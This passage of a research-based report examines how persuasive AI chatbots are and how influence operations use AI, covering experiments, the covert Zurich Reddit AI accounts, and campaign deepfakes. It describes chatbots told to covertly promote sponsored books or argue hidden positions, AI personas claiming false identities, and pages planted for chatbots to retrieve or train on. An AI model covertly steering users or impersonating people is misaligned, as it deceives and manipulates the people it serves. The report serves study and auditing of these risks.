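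Most of these effects did not last. Five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. When the researchers offered donors another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what people gave. In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. A single conversation shortly before a vote could therefore matter much more than the same conversation months earlier.

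If an operator would otherwise have hired canvassers, AI adds the difference between its effect and theirs, which was 5.9 points immediately after the conversation. By the follow-up, AI's lead over human persuaders in general had shrunk to 1.5 points. AI could add much more by holding conversations that nobody would have paid a person to hold, but only if people agree to have them.

### Would a face help?

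A live talking avatar is a language model with a synthetic voice and a moving face, so it combines fake text with fake video. It might hold attention better than text alone, or borrow the authority of someone the viewer recognises. But listening would be slower than reading. At an ordinary speaking rate of 150 words a minute, the AI's average reply would take about two minutes to say, and a listener can't skim it. If AI persuades mainly by supplying many claims, speech would reduce that advantage.

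*Whale You Go Green?* (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, 2026) randomly assigned 576 Americans to discuss sustainability with one of four speaking avatars or a text chatbot, or to have no conversation. The closest comparison is between the chatbot and an avatar of an unnamed woman, which had the same facts and a similar neutral persona. In a simulated shopping task with four choices, people who spoke with that avatar chose, on average, 0.4 more low-packaging products than people who typed to the chatbot. The avatar had no detectable advantage over the chatbot in changing environmental attitudes, and none of the four avatars made people more willing to donate or share climate information than no conversation did.

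This fits the pattern in the experiments with fixed messages, where pictures influenced immediate reactions more than considered opinions. But the text chatbot in this experiment had no measurable effect on product choice, so the result doesn't show what a face would add to text that is already persuasive. Unlike the chatbot, the avatar also had a voice and let people speak, and either difference could explain its advantage.

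Typed conversation can persuade people about as much as ordinary video. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) compared a chatbot with a three-minute video of a teacher arguing that undocumented immigrants should pay lower, in-state college fees. They chose the video because it had been unusually persuasive in earlier research. On a five-point scale, the chatbot moved opinion by 0.36 points and the video by 0.35. Five weeks later, both effects had faded by a similar amount, to 0.21 and 0.20. A second experiment with 30- to 60-second campaign adverts also found no advantage for the chatbot.

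The models have since improved. Three of the same researchers tested newer chatbots in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), and this time the chatbots outperformed campaign adverts. A good text conversation now seems to persuade people who are already paying attention better than professional campaign videos do.

### The secret experiment on Reddit

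The best-known attempt to test AI persuasion outside a survey was made without its subjects' consent. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Their draft paper, since withdrawn, reported that the accounts changed posters' minds three to six times as often as human commenters did.

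*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments after Reddit allowed the moderators to release them. For some comments, the researchers behind them had used other models to infer the original poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from past posts. For each reply, they generated sixteen candidates and had a model choose the best. In 43% of the comments, the AI claimed an identity or experience of its own, sometimes a profession or a personal trauma.

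The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment only after it had ended. Users and moderators objected to the hidden automation, invented identities and profiling without consent. Reddit banned the accounts, its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and the principal investigator received a formal warning.

The reported success rate is weak evidence of how persuasive AI would be elsewhere. People who post on r/ChangeMyView have asked for counterarguments, and success meant that a poster publicly credited a comment with changing their view, which may reflect politeness as well as persuasion. Ordinary commenters choose their own threads and often write in haste, so they are a poor comparison for the best of sixteen drafts. The experiment also cannot separate the quality of the arguments from the effect of lying about who was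 making them, which a human troll could also do.

It is better evidence about how easily AI can join a real discussion under false identities. Text makes this especially easy, because a model can generate a different life history for every thread without a matching face or voice.

### Who would choose to talk?

Outside experiments, a chatbot can persuade people only if they choose to talk to it. Chen and colleagues bought adverts on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to chat with their bot. Of the 8,253 users who saw an advert, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages.

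Differences in reach can easily outweigh the advantage of conversation. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* notes that some digital content reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content. In the 2025 experiments, conversation was only about one and a half times as persuasive as a short written message. On that estimate, a propagandist would do equally well by showing the fixed message to about 50% more people.

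Chen and colleagues estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for a video advert. The chatbot's advantage depends on their assumption that chatbots would keep all of their survey effect in ordinary life, while video adverts would keep only 1% of theirs. That 1% was the lowest guess among the twelve experts they consulted, whose median guess was 14%. At 14%, the video would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, and even a chatbot twice as persuasive as the one they tested would cost several times as much.

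Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot could avoid this problem by working its arguments into everyday use. They built a general-purpose assistant, which 3,160 American voters used for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some participants' assistants quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The others used an unmodified assistant, and some had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

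The eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero, although a three-question scale detected a slight shift. The single open conversation moved support by 21 points.

Four in ten people assigned to the covert version never encountered an argument about basic income, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. When the assistant did raise the subject, it typically said 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Lack of exposure doesn't fully explain the covert version's weaker effect, because the estimated effect on people who did receive an argument was only about a fifth of the open conversation's.

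The contrast between 1 and 21 also exaggerates the difference somewhat, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while some of the covert arguments were weeks old. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening in the last 24 hours, receiving a covert argument had about two-fifths of the open conversation's effect. That subgroup was not random, so the figure is only suggestive, but it is consistent with persuasion fading quickly.

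Campaigns can start conversations with voters by text message, and some reportedly already use AI for this, so they may not have to wait for people to seek out a chatbot. In an experiment described in Scientific American, chatbots arguing for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump moved Americans a couple of points towards the chatbot's candidate. If both parties reach the same voters with equally good chatbots, much of the effect should cancel out. Less would cancel if one side had better models or reached more people, and the companies that supply the models could affect the balance by deciding what the models will argue for.

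An honest persuader may not be at much of a disadvantage against a dishonest one, since fabrication seemed to help so little. But opposing persuaders can cancel each other out only when people hear from both. Someone who is choosing a product, deciding whether to donate, or being targeted by a conversational scam usually hears from only one.

### When the persuader is a trusted assistant

The exposure problem largely disappears when the user starts the conversation. Someone who asks an assistant for a recommendation is already paying attention and often has no firm preference to overcome.

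In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one from a real catalogue. The researchers secretly designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used a search engine that ranked sponsored books near the top, while others asked a chatbot built on one of five leading models.

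| Method of promotion | Participants who chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to promote them and hide its intent | 40.7% |

The chat format made little difference by itself. The instruction to persuade changed people's choices, and adding labels did not reduce its effect by a statistically significant amount. The chatbot raised the share of people choosing a sponsored book by about 39 percentage points compared with paid promotion in an ordinary search engine. Because it uses an existing form of promotion as the baseline, this is one of the few experiments that meas ​ures something close to an added effect.

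Steering someone between unfamiliar novels is much easier than changing their vote, so this result doesn't contradict the small effect of covert political argument. The participants also risked little, and most of those who had kept their book instead of taking a $1 bonus still kept it after learning about the sponsorship. A similar nudge towards a bad loan or an ineffective treatment could do much more harm. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested a Google model with hidden goals in finance, health and public policy on 10,101 people. The model could change beliefs and behaviour, but its influence varied between topics and countries, so effects on other decisions may be larger or smaller than the effect on book choices.

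A slanted assistant can also influence opinions if the user is already discussing the subject. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with an assistant that either favoured it or gave a balanced view. The favourable version shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, about five times the effect of eight weeks of covert argument about basic income. Three weeks later, the shift was still 0.10 standard deviations.

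People rarely talk to chatbots about elections. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, for one week in September 2026. About 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. A company that controls a popular assistant could still reach many people through a small share of its conversations, without paying for adverts or creating fake accounts.

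Users often don't notice when a chatbot is trying to influence them. When Salvi and colleagues' chatbot promoted sponsored books, only 22% of participants reported any bias, and 15% did when it hid its intent. In the basic income experiment, people who used the covert assistant rated it as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it, so a company might lose customers if its chatbot pushed them harder.

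Outside auditors have a better chance, because they can ask an assistant the same question repeatedly and compare its answers over time. But searching for obviously manipulative language may not be enough, because Akbulut and colleagues found that how often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict whether it changed people's minds. In the book experiment, the tactics most closely linked to success were adding caveats to the unsponsored books and describing them blandly, which an auditor would miss by reading only the recommendation for the sponsored book.

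## Does machine-written text add anything to what human trolls already did?

Governments paid people to argue online under false names well before a program could do it. Language models have since made these operations more productive, more fluent in foreign languages and harder to recognise from their wording. Investigators have found much less evidence that the operations now change more minds. Two operations that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 got their material into the news, but both used methods older than AI, and one relied on paid human staff.

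### The Internet Research Agency and its audience

The best-known troll operation is the Internet Research Agency, an organisation closely linked to the Russian government, whose staff posed as Americans during the 2016 presidential election. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* reports that, at the agency's height, a team of 400 published almost 1,000 items a week across 470 pages, accounts and groups. The items, which included tweets, memes and blog posts, reached an estimated 126 million people on Facebook. The team averaged only about two and a half items per person a week, so either the count misses much of what the staff produced or they spent little of their time writing.

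Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users repeatedly and matched the answers to the posts in each person's timeline. In the last month before the vote, the average timeline contained about four Russian posts a day, along with 106 from national news organisations and 35 from politicians.

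Even that average overstates what most people saw. One per cent of respondents, about 15 people, accounted for 70% of the exposures, and the typical respondent saw no Russian posts in a given week. Strong Republicans received roughly nine times as many posts as Democrats or independents, so a campaign meant to help Donald Trump was mostly reaching people who already supported him.

Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure to Russian posts and changes in people's attitudes, polarisation or votes. They can't rule out a small effect, which could matter in a close election, and 15 people are too few to show much about the most heavily exposed. They studied Twitter, not Facebook, and counted a post as an exposure whether or not anyone read it. But they would probably have detected a large effect on ordinary users.

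By election day, 75% to 80% of exposures to the posts came through retweets, mainly from ordinary accounts that the respondents followed. One per cent of the Russian accounts produced 89% of the posts that appeared in people's timelines. A language model could easily create more accounts like the other 99%, whose posts hardly anyone saw, but it is much less clear that it could create more of the few whose posts real people wanted to retweet.

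### Is writing the hard part?

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, accept that AI makes false material much cheaper to create. But in *How to Prepare for the Deluge of Generative AI on Social Media*, a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that the larger cost is getting that material into people's feeds, and that a generator does not reduce that cost.

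Their main example is an AI-generated image of an explosion at the Pentagon, which caused a brief panic and affected the stock market. The image was crude, and an old photograph of a bombing might have worked as well. The hoax spread because the account that posted it had a blue tick, which made it look like a news organisation, and because verified accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers repeated it.

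Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations for OpenAI, said in an interview carried by Michigan Public (2024) that AI helped propaganda operators produce more material and translate it, but not with their main challenge, distribution. The operations that OpenAI had just shut down all mixed AI-generated material with human work. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) reported that the company's services had not significantly increased their audiences.

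In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), Simon, Altay and Mercier doubt that a larger supply of false stories would matter much, even if distributing them were easy. Such stories are already plentiful and free, yet the average internet user consumes very few of them. The people who consume many tend to be strong partisans or to distrust institutions, and they have no trouble finding stories that suit them. Since attention is limited, most of the extra stories should go unread.

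Better-written misinformation should also change little, because most people would never see it. Reliable news organisations can use AI to improve their work too. Simon and colleagues cite an estimate that the appeal of misinformation would have to rise 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news to tip the balance in its favour.

The argument about demand fits websites that people choose to visit better than it fits trolls, because people can read a stranger's comment under a post about school closures without looking for false news. Simon and colleagues also relied mostly on evidence from rich democracies. They set aside as speculative the possibility that chatbots would befriend people at scale before feeding them false claims, which is close to what the 2026 *Science* paper on AI swarms describes.

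The argument about distribution is stronger, but it treats writing and distribution as more separate than they are. To build an audience, a troll has to answer comments, keep a persona consistent and sometimes persuade an editor to accept an article, and much of that work is writing. A model can do many of the tasks that earn trolls trust and attention, although it can't make a platform trust a new account or give readers more time.

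### What cheaper writing saves

Micah Musser's *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023) treats this as an economic question. The answer depends on an operation's other costs, and a calculation with invented figures shows why.

Suppose a troll takes ten minutes to write a post and two minutes to check one drafted by a model. If four drafts in five are usable, each usable post takes 2 ÷ 0.8 = 2.5 minutes of labour, 75% less than writing one by hand. Even a poor model would save time as long as more than one draft in five was usable, since at one in five each usable post takes 2 ÷ 0.2 = 10 minutes.

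But the operation also pays for accounts, phone numbers, ways of hiding its location, adverts and managers. If writing takes up 20% of the budget, a 75% saving on writing cuts total spending by only 15%.

| Writing's share of the original budget | Saving on the whole budget | Posts for the same money |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | 1.2 times as many |
| 50% | 37.5% | 1.6 times as many |
| 80% | 60% | 2.5 times as many |

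The last column assumes that every extra post needs the same spending on everything besides writing. In the first row, even a perfect model whose drafts needed no checking would save at most 20%.

Operators also use AI for tasks other than writing, though. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes Chinese operators who asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions across several platforms. They also had it polish internal reports on keeping accounts active and avoiding Facebook's detection systems. If this help makes accounts cheaper to run, the total saving could be much larger than what operators spend on writing.

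One advantage of AI that wouldn't appear in a budget is fluency. In a Russian operation that OpenAI exposed in August 2026, the operators told ChatGPT to remove any linguistic sign that they were Russian. The parts of the operation that didn't use ChatGPT revealed more about its origin. Their website, whose articles OpenAI's models had not written, called Germany's former "traffic-light" government "the Svetofor coalition". OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) explains that *svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian and several related languages, and that an English or German speaker would be very unlikely to think of it.

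As DiResta pointed out, varied wording removes the repeated phrases that exposed earlier operations. It might also make repetition more convincing. In what researchers call a CopyPasta campaign, many accounts post the same message, because people tend to judge a claim truer after seeing it several times. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* considers what happens if a model rewords every copy. Readers still see the claim repeated, but the different wordings make the posts look more like they come from many people who independently agree.

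A false majority may be more useful to an operator than any single argument, since a reader who ignores the reasoning can still notice which side seems to be winning. But platforms can also compare the accounts' creation dates, posting times, network addresses and contacts, so rewording the posts defeats only one simple method of detection.

### A propaganda site before and after AI

DCWeekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet, offers a rare comparison of the same operation with and without AI. The BBC and researchers at Clemson University revealed in December 2023 that it belonged to a Russian influence operation. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, could date the start of AI use to about 20 September 2023 because the operators carelessly published some of the model's notes with the articles. In one note, the model wrote that the article favoured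 Republicans and Trump and portrayed Democrats and Biden negatively.

Until then, the operators had copied articles from a few sites, mainly the right-wing American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT, with only minor edits. Afterwards they used OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite articles, many of them from Fox News and Russian state media, with the slant they wanted. They also had a model score possible articles for importance, presumably to help decide which to use.

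Wack and colleagues analysed 22,889 articles published between April and November 2023. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had in the busier part of the period before it. The operators had slowed down in the two months before the switch, so comparing against those months would have exaggerated the increase.

The subjects changed as well. References to guns and crime increased, even after Wack and colleagues accounted for coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel. To measure the range of subjects, they used a statistical model that treats each article as a mixture of 28 topics, and then calculated the entropy of the mixture:

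*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*,

where *pᵢ* is the share of the article that belongs to topic *i*. An article entirely about one topic scores zero, and one that covers many topics equally gets the highest score. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45.

That average measures how mixed each article was, not quite how many subjects the site covered. A newspaper with 28 articles, each on a different topic, would score zero. The operators could now draw on Russian-language articles and on mainstream ones that lacked the slant they wanted, which is better evidence of a wider range. Before, they had been limited to English-language sites that already had that slant.

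In a test with 880 people, the articles written with AI were no less persuasive than the site's earlier articles, and readers found the site no less credible. A test of that size could miss a small decline. But GPT-3 was already an old model in 2023, and a current model would presumably do better.

If every article had kept the same number of readers and the same effect on each reader, the site's influence would have risen 2.4-fold. The true increase was probably much smaller, because readership doesn't grow in proportion to the number of articles published. Wack and colleagues also can't rule out that the operators changed something else at the same time, such as the number of staff.

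Most of the articles were meant to make the site look like a working newspaper. The operation seems to have been mainly a way to launder more than a dozen carefully invented stories, largely about Ukrainian corruption. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated the false claim that Volodymyr Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts. AI-written filler may have made that story's source look more respectable, but copied filler had served the same purpose until September.

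DCWeekly therefore only partly supports either side. It shows that AI can raise output without reducing quality, but the alternative was copying and pasting, which costs almost nothing. The operators benefited more from the disguise and consistent slant that AI provided than from savings on writers' wages. They may also have become more resilient, because after the exposure they quickly set up similar sites posing as newspapers from other American cities, so losing one site did them little harm.

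### What investigators have found since

Most operations that investigators have exposed since then have produced a lot of material but reached few people. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), a report for the analysis firm Graphika, reviewed nine of them and found that operators mostly used AI to produce poor material faster. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, like many researchers, had expected it to bring more sophisticated campaigns. A Russian operation called CopyCop set up more than 200 websites in 2025 and sometimes left its instructions to the model in the headlines. A network probably based in China used AI to disguise articles from the state broadcaster CGTN, then illustrated some of them with pictures that had CGTN's logo on them.

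The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS (2026), detected 540 incidents of foreign manipulation in 2025. AI was involved in 147 of them, up from 41 in 2024. The EEAS judged that much of the AI-generated material was still of low quality, and that its overall impact was limited because few real users engaged with it.

The figure of 147 combines text with images, audio and video, so it can't show how much text contributed. It also depends on which platforms the analysts could get data from. About 88% of the material they recorded came from X, partly because researchers can get data from it more easily than from most other platforms. Any AI text good enough to pass as human writing would also be missing from the count.

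Two Six Technologies, an American contractor that sells monitoring of influence operations, has instead described a trend towards fewer but better posts. Its finding deserves some caution, because a vendor has an interest in describing a threat that customers can't spot themselves. The finding doesn't necessarily contradict Graphika's, since careful operators could be posting less while careless ones post more.

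OpenAI's investigations give more detail, because the company can read what operators ask its models to do. It rates each operation on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far the material spreads, not whether it changes anyone's mind. A Category One operation stays on a single platform and doesn't spread beyond its own accounts. A Category Three operation uses several platforms and shows some signs of reaching real audiences.

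| Operation and date of OpenAI's report | Main activity | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Two Chinese campaigns, June 2026 | Short comments and images about data centres, technology and tariffs | 1 |
| Russian "International Burke Institute", August 2026 | Posts promoting an invented research institute | Low 3 |
| Iranian "Bogus Bylines", October 2026 | Articles by invented journalists | 4 |
| Russian "Dark Clark", October 2026 | A front organisation, forged documents and fake audio | 5 |

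Until October, the results had been consistently poor. In one of the Chinese campaigns, the operators posed as Americans worried that data centres were raising their electricity bills, a concern many real Americans share. Most of the posts got little or no visible response. A year earlier, OpenAI (2025) had found a Russian operation using several AI tools and making more short videos, yet its main account about Africa had 172 followers. The Russian operation exposed in August 2026 did better on the messaging service Telegram, where its channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

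OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes two operations that broke the record of failure sceptics had pointed to. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026) reported that few of the campaigns OpenAI tracks rate above a 1 or a 2, and that these were the first OpenAI considered high-impact. But the details of the two operations show that machine-written comments were not the reason they spread.

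### Forged documents and invented institutes

The Iranian operation invented at least seven journalists and pitched articles about the war between the United States and Iran to real publications. The operators used ChatGPT to improve long articles, prepare pitches and draft reports. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, they placed or syndicated nearly 100 articles in roughly a dozen small and medium-sized outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. One outlet had almost two million Facebook followers. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which attracted little attention.

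Russian military intelligence had used the same trick with "Alice Donovan", an invented journalist, until plagiarism helped expose the network. With a language model, the operators don't need to plagiarize, and someone who writes poor English can submit a polished article. Still, the articles reached readers because editors at those outlets published them, and Donovan's success suggests that some of those editors would have accepted articles written without AI.

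Dark Clark was more ambitious. Russian operators used the name of an invented woman, Mia Clark, to run a front in Latin America called the Social Research Center. They put local researchers on salary and directed their work. The researchers, who apparently did not know who employed them, wrote most of the centre's material themselves. The wider operation was mainly meant to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region, but it also interfered in politics in Argentina and Bolivia.

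The operators used ChatGPT to create supposedly leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. In one fake recording, an employee of Bolivia's state water company claimed that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz during anti-government protests. The Bolivian government issued a denial. The public heard the script as audio, so the recording's effect can't be attributed to text or audio alone.

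The operation also used an ordinary email effectively. Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network*, reports that the operators posed as education officials in Lima and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whom Russian propaganda uses to portray Ukraine as a Nazi state. The operators told their superiors that some schools complied and sent back photographs. They sometimes exaggerated in such reports, but OpenAI confirmed that articles about the events appeared in the media, and one drew a response from a Polish member of the European Parliament.

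A forged memo or official email, like a recording, matters only if people think it is genuine, whereas a troll's comment can persuade through its argument even if its author is invented. A single forgery can be enough if it reaches one headteacher or journalist who spreads the story. The number of forgeries therefore hardly matters, and neither does the low cost of producing text, which is the usual reason given for calling it dangerous. AI mainly helps by letting a Russian speaker, for example, write convincingly as a Peruvian official.

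Forgers and front organisations existed long before language models, and OpenAI said that both operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". The August case shows that an invented institute needs little AI writing. The International Burke Institute claimed to have famous experts such as Noam Chomsky and published an index of national sovereignty that favoured Russia. OpenAI checked 36 articles linked to the institute's supposed experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write posts advertising the site.

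For these two uses, the added effect of AI is probably modest so far, but it could grow. An operation that needed salaried researchers to produce more than 60 articles could now generate passable ones without them, and would no longer risk an employee talking to a reporter. But it would lose the contacts and credibility that real researchers bring, which may be why the operators hired people even though they already had ChatGPT.

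### Articles written for chatbots to read

Some propagandists now write mainly for machines. A page that no person visits can still influence people if a chatbot relies on it when answering their questions. Developers may include the page in a model's training data, so that its claims affect what the model learns. Or the chatbot may find the page when it searches the web to answer a question, and then summarise it.

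The second way is quicker, and probably easier to exploit on obscure subjects. Thousands of reliable articles discuss an American presidential candidate, so a few planted ones would be a small share of the coverage. A candidate for county commissioner may have almost no coverage, so a fake local newspaper could easily supply half of what the chatbot finds.

A network exposed in October 2026 seems to fit this strategy. CyberScoop's *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot* (2026) reported that fake local news sites across 14 American states were publishing material about political races for AI programs to collect. Researchers believed the aim was to make chatbots favour particular candidates. The EEAS also suspects a Russian network, Portal Kombat, of flooding the web with low-quality articles in many languages to influence what language models learn.

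*Fake Think Tanks, AI Influence Campaigns, and the Outbreak Nobody Is Watching* (Orr Bueno, 2026) describes the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, a fake American think tank that a marketing firm created while working for the Israeli government. It published more than 100 unsigned reports in little more than a week, apparently to influence search engines and AI assistants. Human writers would have had to finish about a dozen reports a day to match that pace.

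The sceptical arguments are weakest when false text reaches people through a chatbot. The person asking the question doesn't want misinformation and may be trying to avoid it. The operator doesn't need followers, because the chatbot already has an audience. Marketers have long used the same method, filling the web with junk pages to manipulate search rankings, but a search engine shows the site's name beside each link. A chatbot can include the claim in a fluent answer, and a user who doesn't check the sources won't see that it came from an unknown newspaper.

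None of these cases shows that the method works. Publishing articles for chatbots is easy, but changing their answers is harder because developers filter training data and search tools rank some sources above others. Even a successful operation would reach only people who ask a relevant question. Anthropic's figures for Claude suggest that few people ask about elections, though a small audience could matter in a county race.

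### Would anyone notice a successful operation?

Nearly everything known about AI-written propaganda comes from operations that were caught. If clumsy operators are easier to catch, the known cases will make AI look less effective than it is. Investigators identified DCWeekly's use of AI from stray instructions and traced the disguised Chinese articles to CGTN through a logo, mistakes that a more careful operator would have avoided.

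OpenAI's evidence has a similar gap, because the company sees only people who use its own models. According to OpenAI, Chinese strategy for such operations emphasises models that operators run on their own machines. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in concluding that its products add little to propaganda. Graphika and the EEAS have the opposite incentive, because a serious threat would strengthen the case for their work. Their agreement that real engagement is low is therefore more convincing.

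The secret experiment on Reddit shows that AI personas can go unnoticed in a real community for months, and a government could presumably run such personas undetected too. But users of that forum had asked strangers to argue with them, which made it unusually easy for the personas to reach readers.

An operation can hide its authors more easily than its results. If a false story persuaded millions of people, journalists and pollsters would probably notice it even if they never found out who started it. An operation could more plausibly succeed unnoticed through many small nudges, such as faking a majority in hundreds of local groups. In November 2025, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy discussed leaked documents in which the Chinese company GoLaxy claimed to use AI to profile people and write messages tailored to them. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy had seen no compelling evidence that anyone had run such a campaign.

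Low engagement and high reach are both weak evidence of whether a campaign succeeded. The Iranian articles drew few comments but appeared in outlets with substantial audiences, and outsiders can't count the people who read an article without responding. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy also note that French investigators judged CopyCop's visibility to be very high even though its posts received minimal engagement. The Internet Research Agency's posts reached an enormous number of people, but Eady and colleagues found no measurable change in how Twitter users voted.

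Continued spending on these operations is also weak evidence that they work. Dark Clark's operators used ChatGPT extensively to write reports for their superiors, and some reports exaggerated successes or credited the operators with events they hadn't caused. Officials who pay for propaganda may know less about its effects than outside researchers do. DiResta warned in 2020 that the supply of disinformation would soon be infinite, but the summary of her October 2026 article, *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, says only that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns and leaves open whether they influence public opinion.

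On present evidence, a large hidden effect on national opinion seems unlikely, but small effects in particular communities are quite possible and would be hard to detect. To settle the question, researchers would need something like the 2016 study, which surveyed the same people over time and linked their answers to what they had seen. Eady and colleagues could do this because Twitter had identified the Russian accounts. Researchers would now need platforms to identify accounts that can no longer be recognized by their wording, as well as records of what chatbots had told the people surveyed.

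## What have fake images and video done in elections and wars?

Researchers who reviewed the 2024 elections found few recorded cases of AI fakes, though many commentators had expected them to do serious damage. In one well-known collection, half the cases weren't meant to deceive anyone. AI video has since become much more common in American campaign adverts and in false reports of fighting. During the 2026 war between Iran, Israel and the United States, AI fakes drew hundreds of millions of views, but much of the false footage was still old film with a new caption.

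### The elections of 2024

Nearly half the world's population could vote in the 2023–24 elections. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* quotes some of the forecasts for those elections, including one of a "tech-enabled Armageddon".

Kapoor and Narayanan, who had argued in 2023 that the hard part of propaganda was distributing it, later compared such forecasts with 78 cases of AI use in the 2024 elections that the magazine WIRED had collected. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, reports that 39 of the cases involved no intent to deceive. Some were parodies, and in others, chatbots got facts about an election wrong. One Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis typed messages for a clone of it to read out.

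For the other 39 cases, they estimated that a photo editor, video editor or voice actor would have charged no more than a few hundred dollars for something similar. In the best-known case, a phone message used a clone of Joe Biden's voice to tell people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. The man who made the audio said it took him 20 minutes and cost $1, according to the fact-checking site PolitiFact. An impersonator could have recorded the same message. AI may have saved the political consultant behind the call a few hundred dollars, far less than the $6 million that American regulators fined him.

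Cheapfakes were also much more common than deepfakes. Kapoor and Narayanan cite the News Literacy Project, an American educational group, which counted seven times as many cheapfakes as AI fakes in misinformation about the US election. In Bangladesh the ratio was more than 20 to one. In India, somebody cut the word "not" out of a speech by the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi, so that he appeared to predict victory for Narendra Modi.

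The WIRED collection leaves out fakes that nobody recognised as AI, as a reader of Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter pointed out. The cost estimates have a different weakness, because they treat each fake as a single purchase. A thousand hand-made clips at $300 each would cost $300,000, while a thousand generated clips of 30 seconds now cost about $3,000. That saving could matter a great deal to someone who wants a new clip every hour, though not to someone who needs one phone message.

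The IPIE's *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025) counted 215 incidents across the 50 countries that held competitive national elections in 2024, with at least one in 40 of them. Accounts of the incidents described AI's role as harmful in 69% of cases. But the panel built its database from media reports (IPIE press release, 2025), and reporters have more reason to cover a fake scandal than a candidate's machine-translated speech. These descriptions are also much weaker evidence of harm than measurements would be.

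Candidates and parties produced 25% of the incidents and foreign actors 20%. The source of another 46% was unknown, so foreign actors may well have produced more than candidates and parties did. The average was about four incidents per country, which is tiny compared with the ordinary output of a national campaign, even if reporters missed most of them.

### AI used openly

People who make propaganda often have good reasons not to hide their use of AI. In a 2025 interview study, Indian influencers, political consultants and advertisers wanted to persuade people more than to deceive them, and they often made their use of AI obvious to lower their legal and reputational risks. Indonesia's Prabowo Subianto, a former general accused of human rights abuses, campaigned in 2024 with likeable AI-generated cartoons of himself that nobody could have mistaken for photographs.

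Creators who use AI to deceive are unlikely to tell an interviewer, so the Indian evidence probably understates deception. But the same researchers also interviewed fact-checkers, journalists and officials in Taiwan, whose job is to catch deception, and these interviewees also saw it as only part of the problem. They worried more broadly about attempts to make certain political storylines look more common than they were. AI helped these attempts by translating messages, converting them from one medium to another and helping them evade detection.

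American campaigns adopted AI video quickly. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-generated adverts in the 2024 elections and far more before the November 2026 midterms.

| Count | AI adverts found | Spending on them | Share with no AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 33 | About $20 million | 52% |
| Early September 2026 | 164 | Just under $80 million | 69% |
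| To 11 October 2026 | 220 | More than $137 million | More than 70% |

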